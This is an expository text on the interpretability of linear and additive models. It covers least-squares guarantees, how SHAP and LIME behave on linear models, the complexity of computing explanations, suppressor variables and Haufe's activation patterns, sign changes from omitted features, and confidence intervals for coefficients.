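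Liu and colleagues predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using data on 21,023 hospital admissions. An ensemble of 1,000 trees had an R² of 0.32. Ten extracted rules reached 0.31, a single decision tree 0.21 and a linear model 0.19. Requiring an interpretable model therefore lowered R² by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the class of interpretable models allowed.

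## What linear models guarantee that other models do not

The linear model had the lowest R² in the intensive-care comparison. People still choose linear models, partly because they have several mathematical guarantees that ensembles and neural networks lack. These guarantees concern the fitted formula, the fitting procedure and the explanations a computer can extract.

### The same effect for every case

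A linear model with k features has the form

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

If feature j rises by one unit, the output changes by bⱼ, regardless of the feature's starting value or the values of the other features. Each feature's effect is therefore constant, and the effects of different features add up.

Suppose a lender predicts the loss on a loan as $200, plus $20 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use, plus $300 for each late payment. An applicant who uses ten more percentage points of the limit and has one more late payment has a predicted loss $500 higher, whatever the rest of the record looks like. In the two-level FICO tree, the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the record. Raising the external risk estimate from 74 to 79 changes the classification of an applicant whose accounts average 50 months old, but not of one whose accounts average 72 months.

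Both properties belong to the formula. Real losses may rise faster at high balances, and the model would still charge $20 for every point.

### A single solution with a formula

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training sample. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, give the standard solution:

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

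Here X is a table with one row per training case, one column per feature and a column of ones for the constant, and y is the list of outcomes. With a single feature, the slope is the covariance of the feature and the outcome divided by the feature's variance.

The inverse in the formula exists only if no column of X is a weighted sum of the others. A lender who includes both monthly and annual income breaks this condition. A coefficient of 1 on annual income gives the same predictions as a coefficient of 12 on monthly income, or as −1 on annual and 24 on monthly income, so the lender cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. A model can include both a feature and its square, because the square is not a weighted sum of the feature and a constant.

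When the condition holds, two analysts with the same data get the same coefficients, apart from rounding. They don't have to choose a starting point or a random seed, as they would with a neural network. However, a slightly different sample can still give very different coefficients.

### The best line through a curve

The true relationship is rarely a straight line, which raises the question of what the coefficients estimate. Buja and colleagues answer it by defining the target without assuming that the model is correct. The best linear approximation is the linear function with the smallest expected squared error over the whole population:

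β = argmin E[(Y − βᵀX)²] = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹E[XY],

where X now stands for the features of one randomly drawn case, with a 1 for the constant, and Y for its outcome. This target exists for almost any source of data with numerical features. It is unique as long as no feature is a weighted sum of the others in the population. Its errors have two parts, the gap between the line and the true average outcome, which Buja and colleagues call nonlinearity, and the noise around that average.

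The best line can fit poorly even when the outcome has no noise. Let y = x², with x uniform on [−1, 1]. The covariance of x and x² is zero, because the left half of the curve cancels the right half. The best line is therefore flat, at the average of x², which is 1/3. Its mean squared error is the variance of x², or 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45.

On [0, 1], the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12. The variance of x is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The error is 4/45 − 1/12 = 1/180.

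| Range of x | Best slope | Mean squared error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 4/45 | 0% |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | 1/180 | 94% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/180 | 94% |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 1/180 | 99% |

For any range from a to b, the slope is a + b and the error is (b − a)⁴/180. Halving the range divides the error by 16, so a line can look nearly perfect if the data cover only a narrow range. The slope of 0 in the top row does not mean that x is irrelevant, because x determines y completely.

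Buja and colleagues prove that the best slopes depend on the distribution of the features if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. Two banks could therefore collect the same features, fit the same model and get different coefficients, even if borrowers with identical records behaved identically at both. If losses rise slowly at low balances and steeply at high ones, the bank whose customers owe more will find the larger slope. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls ignoring the distribution of the features "perilous under misspecification".

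The slope of a fitted line still has a meaning when the true relationship is curved. Buja and colleagues show that it is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of cases, with more weight on pairs whose x values are further apart. For y = x², the slope between two cases is the sum of their x values, so the fitted slope is 0 if x is evenly spread over [−1, 1] and 1 if it is evenly spread over [0, 1]. With several features, the same result holds for each feature after subtracting the part of it that the others predict linearly.

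They apply this to the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for vacant property was 4.6, which means that after adjustment for the other features, differences in homelessness between tracts averaged 4.6 people per percentage point of difference in vacancy. People usually interpret the coefficient instead as a comparison between tracts that match on every other feature, but few such pairs may exist.

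Other kinds of model can have more than one best approximation. For y = x² on [−1, 1], the best tree with one split has an error of 11/180, lower than the best line's 16/180. But the tree can split at about 0.71 or −0.71 with the same error, so an analyst could truthfully report either threshold as the best one.

### Where attribution methods agree

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how much a feature matters to a prediction. For a linear model, several of these measures reduce to simple functions of the feature's coefficient. For example, the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a feature, equals the coefficient.

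SHAP takes its method from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. It reveals a case's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the expected output when each feature appears. Under the marginal definition, it fills in the hidden features with values drawn from the data, without regard to the revealed ones. For a linear model, revealing feature j then replaces the feature's average with its actual value. The output changes by the same amount in every order, so the SHAP value is

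bⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ).

The result depends on the marginal definition. Conditional SHAP fills in the hidden features with values typical of cases that share the revealed ones. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and the model ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a case where both equal 1, marginal SHAP assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂, even though the coefficient of x₂ is zero, because revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8.

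Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that a simplified version of LIME also gives explanations proportional to the coefficients. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave about 11.4 for the first feature and −4.1 for the second, although the two matter equally. It correctly gave about zero for eight features that the model did not use. When they lowered the setting that controls locality from 1 to 0.53, the value for the second feature also became about zero.

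In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg extended the analysis to the software's default version, leaving out only its penalty on large weights. By default, LIME divides each feature's range into four bins holding equal numbers of training cases. With many sampled inputs, its coefficient for a linear model is

bⱼ × (mean of the case's own bin − average of the other bins' means).

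The next table applies this to the lender's $20 per percentage point, assuming that balances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Applicant's balance | Gradient | SHAP | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | $20 per point | −$20 | −$333 | $0 |
| 55% | $20 per point | $100 | $333 | $0 |
| 95% | $20 per point | $900 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

All the methods use the same coefficient, but they measure different things. The gradient measures what another point of balance would add, and SHAP measures the applicant's distance from the average. LIME compares the applicant's bin with the others, so its value can switch sign at a bin boundary or become zero when an analyst changes the number of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the second effect undesirable. Agreement "up to scale" is therefore weak, because each feature has its own scale, which can be zero or negative.

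LIME behaves more uniformly on text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that, for a linear model of documents, LIME's score for each word is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its value. That value is higher when the word appears often in the document and rarely elsewhere. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found a similar result for images when LIME blacks out parts of them. A region's score is the sum of each pixel's value times its coefficient.

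Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that attribution methods generally lack a clear interpretation because different methods identify very different features as important. On a linear model, an analyst can at least trace the differences to the choice of baseline. But agreement on a linear model is only a minimum test. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can assign a feature a positive influence on a decision tree's output even when that output is constant near the case being explained.

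### Explanations that a computer can find quickly

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their predictions. The models take yes-or-no features and output "yes" or "no". The linear models output "yes" if a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold.

Suppose a lender gives 4 points for late payments, 3 for a high balance, 2 for a new account and 1 for a recent inquiry, and refuses anyone with 5 or more points. An applicant with all four has 10 points. To find the fewest changes that would reverse the refusal, a computer can remove the items in order, from most points to fewest. Removing the late payments leaves 6 points, and then removing the high balance leaves 3, so the applicant needs at least two changes.

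The same ordering gives the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the others are. Late payments and a high balance guarantee a refusal because they add up to 7, while no single item reaches 5. Sorting works because an item's points never depend on the other items. In a neural network, a feature's effect can depend on the other features, so a computer may have to try combinations. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features out of 50.

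The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues. "Fast" means that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the input. The other entries name classes of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
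| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder still) |
| Is a given set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a "yes"? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

Three questions are therefore easier to answer for linear models than for networks, and the last is equally hard for both in general. For linear models, however, the exact count is fast to compute if the weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard, and a fast approximation exists for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of networks. One question is easier for trees than for linear models and another is easier for linear models than for trees, so the results do not rank either above the other.

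These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easy to analyse. Barceló and colleagues say that their ranking depends on the questions chosen, and they do not present it as the definitive notion of interpretability. The ranking does not take human readers into account, and a computer can quickly find the smallest change even for a linear model with 10,000 features. A sufficient reason must also hold for combinations of features that no applicant has. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the corresponding questions for explanations restricted to realistic inputs.

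A later paper, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), complicates the ranking by comparing explanations of one decision with explanations of a whole model. For networks and trees, the smallest set of features that determines every decision is easier to find than the smallest set for one decision, but for linear models it is harder. To see why, suppose a lender assigns 4, 2, 2 and 1 points to four items and refuses anyone with at least 4 points. The one-point item could change a decision only if the others totalled 3, but their total is always even, so it never matters. With many items and large point values, finding out whether an item ever matters can take an enormous search.

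Linear models can also lose their advantage when combined in an ensemble. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that limiting an ensemble to a few trees makes several types of explanation fast to compute, but limiting one to a few linear models does not.

Under the marginal definition, computing SHAP values for a linear model takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. A direct calculation for a general model must consider every subset of features, and the 23 FICO features have about 8.4 million subsets. Faster methods exist for some models, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) proves that several variants of SHAP are intractable for a wide range of neural networks and tree ensembles.

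Some useful questions are manageable even for these models. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the definition of a sufficient reason. In its global version, a sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the prediction with at least a chosen probability, on average over the data. If the data are a fixed list of cases, such as the 7,844 FICO training customers, a set from which no feature can be dropped can be found quickly, even for a network. Finding such a set for a single prediction remains NP-hard. A lender who wants an overall account of a model therefore has less reason to insist on a linear model than a lender who must explain each refusal.

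### Objections to the special status

Lipton objects that a compact network can be more transparent than a large linear model, and a guarantee about computers does not answer that objection. A linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications for each prediction, while a network with five inputs and one hidden layer of three units needs 18.

Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, reject the claim that linear models are always interpretable, because a person can calculate an output without understanding it. They imagine a rule that diagnoses cancer if 0.3 × (tumour size in square millimetres) + 0.4 × (a measure of shape) + 0.5 × (percentage growth) exceeds 10. They doubt that any patient would accept surgery on this basis, because the sum of a size, a shape and a percentage has no medical meaning. If a doctor measured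 the size in square centimetres instead, its coefficient would change from 0.3 to 30, and size would seem more important than growth.

Changing a feature's units changes its coefficient, which is a good reason not to rank features by their raw coefficients. The predictions and the SHAP values stay the same, since 0.3 per square millimetre times 100 square millimetres equals 30 per square centimetre times 1 square centimetre. Whether adding unlike quantities is a problem depends on the output. In the lender's model, the coefficients convert percentage points and late payments into dollars, which can be added. The cancer score has no unit, so a doctor could not say what a total of 10 means. Huber and colleagues prefer decision trees and logical rules for data that mix unlike quantities, and accept linear models more readily when all the features measure the same thing.

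Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, list eight difficulties and conclude that simple models need as much explanation as complex ones. Their example of nonlinearity is a tourist city where hotel bookings rise with temperature until midsummer heat drives visitors away. A single coefficient would misdescribe this relationship, just as a fitted slope of 0 misdescribes y = x² on [−1, 1].

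Some of the other difficulties are easier to resolve. Linear regression can explain an individual prediction, such as a rejected mortgage, although Salih and Wang write that it cannot because a coefficient is an average over all cases. The model applies the same coefficients to every applicant, so multiplying each one by the applicant's distance from the average for that feature gives an exact breakdown of the prediction. In a two-category model, the sign of each feature's contribution shows which category it favours, though they write that the model does not show this. Standardising a feature does remove its units, as they say, but an analyst who kept the original standard deviation can restore them by dividing the coefficient by it.

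Their concern about fairness applies to every type of model. Correlated features and uncertainty are more serious problems for anyone who reads the coefficients.

### Many features, engineered features and probabilities

Some of the guarantees no longer hold when people use linear models in practice. The table covers three common departures from a short linear regression. Engineered features are features that an analyst calculates from the original data, such as squares, products or ranges. A logistic link is the formula that converts a weighted sum into a probability.

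| Guarantee | Thousands of features | Engineered features | Logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, additive effects | Kept | Kept only for the engineered features | Kept for log odds, lost for probabilities |
| Unique solution | Lost if features outnumber cases | Kept if none is a weighted sum of the others | Usually kept, but without a closed form |
| Well-defined best approximation | Kept, but harder to estimate | Kept | Kept, with a different measure of error |
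| Simple SHAP values | Kept | Kept only for the engineered features | Kept for log odds |
| Fast search for the smallest change | Kept | Can be lost for the original features | Kept |

The American income survey in the previous section had 15,000 features and 4,000 respondents, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the training data equally well. A ridge penalty on large coefficients makes the solution unique, but the coefficients then depend partly on the size of the penalty, which the analyst chooses.

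When a linear model uses engineered features, its coefficients may not equal the effects of the original features. If a model contains 3x + 2x², nobody can change x while holding x² fixed, so the effect of x is 3 + 4x, which varies from case to case, rather than the coefficient 3. Similarly, if a model contains the product of two original features, the effect of each depends on the other.

Ranges are easier to read. According to Lipton, FICO has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, with features that record which range an applicant's value falls in. On the seven-line scorecard, raising the external risk estimate from 74 to 77 changes nothing, but raising it to 79 removes two points. The gradient with respect to the original estimate is zero almost everywhere, so a reader relying on it would wrongly conclude that the estimate does not matter.

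With a logistic link, a coefficient is a constant change in the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. On the FICO scorecard, two extra points multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, but the change in probability depends on the starting score. Going from 4 points to 6 raises the probability of default by about 15 percentage points, while going from 8 to 10 raises it by about 7. A lender who gives applicants SHAP values should therefore specify whether the values refer to log odds or to probabilities.

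Software fits a logistic regression by successive approximation. The solution is unique unless some feature is a weighted sum of the others or the features perfectly separate defaulters from non-defaulters. With perfect separation, the coefficients grow without limit. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the theory of best approximations to other types of regression. If the logistic form is wrong, the fitted coefficients also depend on where the data lie.

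### Additive models without a single slope

A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

f(x) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes each curve as a component model and defines a classifier that checks whether the total reaches a threshold. A feature's effect can now depend on its own value, but still not on the other features. The FICO scorecard is a model of this kind in terms of its original features, with curves made of flat steps.

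Such a model can represent y = x² exactly, on any range. Its description of the curve stays the same when new data come from a different range, whereas the slope of the best-fitting line changes. The reader has to interpret a plot instead of a single number. The benchmark results of Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that the gain in accuracy often justifies this, although some of the advantage of explainable boosting machines over logistic regression may have come from terms for pairs of features.

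Additivity preserves several of the other guarantees. A feature's marginal SHAP value is the height of its curve at the case's value minus the curve's average height, regardless of the other features. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's coefficient for a feature also depends only on that feature's curve. A computer can still use sorting to find the smallest change that reverses a decision, as long as it can find the lowest point of each curve.

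However, the attribution methods no longer share a coefficient. For y = x² with x uniform on [−1, 1], the gradient at x = 0 is 0, but the SHAP value is −1/3, because the output is 1/3 below average. Both values are correct, but they lead to different conclusions about whether x matters at that point. The curves are also not unique, since adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Analysts usually shift each curve so that its average is zero.

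Additive models misrepresent interactions in the same way that linear models misrepresent curvature. Suppose y = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and uniform. If both range over [−1, 1], the best additive approximation is zero everywhere, even though the features together determine y. If both range over [0, 1], it is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, and each feature appears to have a constant positive effect. Adding a term for the pair removes the error, but the effect of x₁ then depends on x₂, so the reader needs a two-dimensional plot to see it.

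## Reading a linear coefficient correctly

People misread linear models despite their mathematical guarantees. A feature's coefficient is the difference in prediction between two cases that differ by one unit in that feature and match on all the other features in the model. In the lender's model of losses, the $300 coefficient for late payments is the difference in predicted loss between two applicants with the same balance, one of whom has one more late payment. In a logistic regression, the difference is in the weighted sum, not the probability.

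This reading is exact and needs no assumptions about the data, but it concerns only the model's predictions. A large coefficient does not imply that the feature is associated with the target, that it is important, or that changing it would change the outcome, though people often make these inferences.

### A useful feature with no link to the target

A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a small classification problem that contains one. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

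x₁ = y + h₁ and x₂ = h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed noise. Suppose that both noises have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.8. The second feature is independent of the label, so a classifier with only x₂ could do no better than guess.

A classifier with only x₁ predicts +1 whenever x₁ is above zero. It is right if the noise does not outweigh the label, which happens 84% of the time. With both features, it can do better. The best estimate of h₁ from x₂ is 0.8x₂, and subtracting this estimate gives

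x₁ − 0.8x₂ = y + (h₁ − 0.8h₂).

The remaining noise has a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. Accuracy rises to 95%, and no classifier can do better on average. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), even though x₂ is not associated with the label.

The coefficient of −0.8 is correct because x₂ helps predict the label once x₁ is known. Among cases where x₁ is 1, the probability that the label is +1 is 99.6% if x₂ is 0, 75% if x₂ is 1 and 3% if x₂ is 2. When x₂ is 2, h₁ is probably close to 1.6. A label of −1 would require h₁ to be 2, which is plausible, while a label of +1 would require it to be 0. However, the coefficient does not imply that cases with a high x₂ have the label −1 more often than other cases.

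Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to change with age, so a model may need to adjust for what is normal at the patient's age, which gives age a nonzero coefficient.

A suppressor can have the largest weight in the model. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed an example with two channels of brain activity in which the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

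The 2026 paper uses a criterion called the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives nonzero importance only to features associated with the target. Reading the coefficients does not meet this criterion, and neither do LIME, gradients, permutation importance, marginal SHAP or conditional SHAP. In the example, shuffling x₂ lowers the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 78% because the classifier then subtracts the wrong noise, so permutation importance would rank x₂ as important. Removing the highlighted features to see whether accuracy falls, a common check on explanations, would appear to confirm the ranking.

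### Turning weights into patterns

In the 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues also proposed a fix, which is to convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. The weights show how to combine the features to recover the label, whereas the activation pattern shows how strongly the recovered signal is present in each feature. To get the pattern, an analyst multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features and divides by the variance of the model's output.

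In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, because the label and the noise each contribute 1. The variance of x₂ is 1 and the covariance is 0.8. The multiplication gives

- for x₁: 2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 1.36;
- for x₂: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0.

The pattern is (1.36, 0). Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, and x₂ gets zero because the subtraction removed it from the output. Dividing by the output's variance, also 1.36, gives (1, 0), the amount of the label in each feature. If the features were uncorrelated, the multiplication would only rescale each weight, and an analyst could read the weights directly.

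Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the truth. For the weights, the correlation was only 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. All three sets of weights were large in a corner of the grid that contained no signal. The weights there were stable from one dataset to the next, so they would have been statistically significant.

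Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that the danger is smaller in practice. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting epilepsy patient's brain and added an artificial signal to some of the channels. With two types of linear classifier, channels without the signal received misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak, and they rarely ranked in the top ten. The experiment used noise from only one patient, and they admit that it is hard to know how strong the signal is in a real problem. A strong signal also does not always prevent misleading weights. In the two-feature example, the optimal weights stay in the ratio 1 to −0.8 however strongly the label affects x₁.

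The pattern also has limitations. For a least-squares model, it is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target, which an analyst can calculate without fitting a model. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, this covariance recovered the signal about as well as the patterns did. The pattern therefore describes the data well but omits much of what the model does. An engineer who stopped measuring x₂ because its entry in the pattern (1.36, 0) is zero would lower the accuracy from 95% to 84%. A pattern can also miss a real association when the covariance is zero, as with x and y = x² on [−1, 1].

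### Patterns for curves and black boxes

A curve in a generalised additive model can slope up or down for a feature that has no association with the target. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the pattern method to such curves with a method called PatternGAM. Because the height of a fitted curve has an arbitrary scale, PatternGAM fits a separate logistic regression for each feature to predict the target from the height of that feature's curve alone. It then multiplies the curve by the resulting coefficient. For a suppressor, this coefficient is close to zero, which flattens the curve.

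Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which researchers know which pixels contain information about the label. PatternGAM was significantly more accurate than both popular attribution methods and the usual reading of the curves. They also applied it to predicting patient deaths from hospital records. They identified one feature as a suppressor, and another as somewhat informative but used by the model in the opposite direction. A third predicted death on its own, but the model did not use it in combination with the others. Nobody knows the true role of each feature in the hospital data, so only the artificial images test whether the method is correct.

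Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the idea to single predictions by black boxes. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear surrogate near the case, as LIME does.
2. Give each training case a weight that falls with its distance from the case being explained.
3. Regress each feature on the surrogate's output across these weighted cases, and use the slopes as the explanation.

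On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the two harder types of image. But on one version, where the shapes vary in position and rotation against correlated noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better, even though they don't use the model.

The results were more mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. The distance is how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The last column gives the share of importance outside the lesions.

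| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, regions scoring above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, regions above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |

PatternLocal had the shortest distance only after Gjølbye and colleagues discarded all but the highest-scoring regions. Even then, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the actual one, placed less importance outside the lesions on average, though its results varied greatly between images. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings against the true maps, which a user would not have. PatternLocal had more settings to tune than most of the other methods, so the tests may overstate how well it performs.

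### Signs that change with the list of features

A coefficient compares cases that match on the other features in the model, so its value depends on which features the analyst included. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The table gives invented figures for one of these features.

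| Group | Number vaccinated | Flu risk if vaccinated | Flu risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older people | 800 | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 younger people | 200 | 2% | 6% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A linear model with vaccination as its only feature has a coefficient of +0.8 percentage points. Adding a feature for old age changes the coefficient to −4. The difference comes from the omitted feature. Older people have a risk 8 points higher, and they make up 80% of the vaccinated but only 20% of the unvaccinated, so

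−4 + 8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.8.

More data would not remove this difference, because each coefficient is correct for its own model. An insurer that knows only whether customers are vaccinated should predict slightly more flu among the vaccinated. A doctor who advises patients on vaccination needs the comparison within age groups. Correlated features can also make estimates unstable in small samples, but that is a separate problem.

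Including every available feature does not always help, as the suppressor example shows. In a model with x₂ alone, its coefficient is zero, which correctly reflects its lack of association with the label. Adding x₁ makes the coefficient negative. An informative feature's coefficient can also become negative when another feature is added. In Bertsimas and colleagues' model of children's ages, weight has a negative coefficient because the model compares children of the same height.

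### Scale and importance

A suppressor's coefficient, like any other, depends on the feature's units. Recording x₂ in units ten times as large would reduce its standard deviation to 0.1 and make its optimal weight −8, compared with 1 for the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that an uninformative feature's weight can therefore be arbitrarily large.

Analysts often standardise coefficients by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation. The result is the change in prediction when that feature increases by one standard deviation, and it does not depend on the feature's units. In the example, the standardised coefficients are 1.41 for x₁ and −0.8 for x₂, so the suppressor still has a nonzero coefficient. Standardising also makes the coefficients depend on who is in the sample. A bank whose customers all have similar balances would get a small standardised coefficient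 for balance, even if each extra percentage point added as much to the predicted loss as at any other bank.

### From prediction to intervention

A feature can be strongly associated with the target and still be a poor guide to action. Lipton describes a model from Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because these patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. The pattern method would not have revealed this problem, since it only removes features with no association with the target.

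Credit scores have a similar weakness. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. The coefficient correctly predicts how much the score will improve, which is useful to an applicant, but the improvement doesn't imply that the applicant has become more likely to repay. Raising the suppressor x₂ by one unit lowers the classifier's output by 0.8 but doesn't change the label at all.

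To predict the effect of an intervention, an analyst must know which features cause which. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that recommending effective changes generally requires complete knowledge of this causal structure, which observational data alone cannot provide. Partial knowledge can still help. Clark and colleagues describe work by Martin and Haufe in which Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes. When Martin and Haufe accounted for the causal relations between the features, the sign reversed.

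### Do simple models share the limits of post-hoc methods?

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who read a linear or additive model usually assume its features are independent, as do users of post-hoc methods. Suppose a model gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 1 and −0.8. If the features were independent, these weights would mean that each one carried its own information about the label. If their noise is correlated, the same weights mean that one feature removes noise from the other. Readers can't distinguish these cases using the weights alone, however few features the model has. Haufe and colleagues therefore consider the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading.

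A defender of simple models could reply that the coefficient of −0.8 describes the model perfectly and that only the inference about the world fails. Haufe and colleagues support part of this reply in their 2013 paper, where they wrote that "misleading" weights are no sign of a badly fitted model. A post-hoc explanation can lead to wrong inferences about the world and can also misdescribe the model itself. Rudin's surrogate that relies on race, for example, would misdescribe the model.

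The reply works for tasks that concern only the model. A loan officer can calculate a score, and an auditor can check which factors the lender used, without knowing whether any feature is a suppressor. But a credit specialist who compares each sign with what lenders know about default needs more than the coefficients. The specialist might reject a good model because a suppressor's sign looks wrong, or accept a false claim about borrowers because the sign seems to support it.

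Checks for discrimination need both kinds of information. Suppose x₂ were a protected characteristic. The classifier's output is unrelated to x₂, so people with high and low values would get the same scores on average. If a regulator ordered the lender to remove x₂, the new classifier would use only x₁, which has a correlation of 0.57 with x₂, so its scores would vary with x₂. However, the original classifier gives different scores to two people who have the same x₁ but different x₂. The coefficient shows this correctly, and the regulator may object to it even though the average scores are equal.

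Haufe and colleagues concede that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, although any of them can still be a suppressor. Having fewer features is an advantage for a five-feature scorecard, because an analyst can list each feature's own association with default next to its points and look into any feature where the two disagree.

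## Putting confidence intervals on a model and on its explanation

A person can read every number in a scorecard, but a different sample of customers might have produced different numbers. A credit specialist who finds an implausible sign therefore has to consider chance as well as suppressor variables. A confidence interval measures the role of chance, but only for a quantity that the analyst has defined. A lender that predicts losses on loans might want an interval for:

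- a coefficient, such as the extra loss per late payment;
- a prediction, such as the loss on one new loan;
- a summary of the model, such as how much its accuracy depends on late payments.

In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe a software package for measuring feature importance. They point out that such an analysis can concern one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, or the population the data came from. An auditor examining a model already in use cares about that model. A lender that retrains its model every year cares about the procedure, and an economist studying why people default cares about the population.

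The usual confidence interval in linear regression is for the population coefficient, which least squares would give with unlimited data. The fitted coefficient doesn't require an interval, because anyone can read it directly from the model.

### The standard error of a slope

With one feature, the least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes:

b = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

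and x̄ is the average of the feature. Suppose that the true relationship is a straight line and that each outcome also contains independent noise with variance σ². The weights add up to zero and Σwᵢxᵢ = 1, so the line contributes exactly the true slope to b. The error in b is the weighted sum of the noise. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of b is σ²Σwᵢ², which simplifies to σ²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². The standard error is its square root:

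SE(b) = σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

With several features, the same argument gives σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ as the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients, and the standard error of each coefficient is the square root of the matching diagonal entry. The analyst estimates σ² by summing the squared residuals (the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values) and dividing by the number of cases minus the number of coefficients.

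Take an invented sample of 100 loans in which the feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The sum of squares is 100 × 2² = 400, so the standard error is 10/20 = 0.5. If the fitted slope is 2.0, the 95% interval is

2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or about 1.0 to 3.0.

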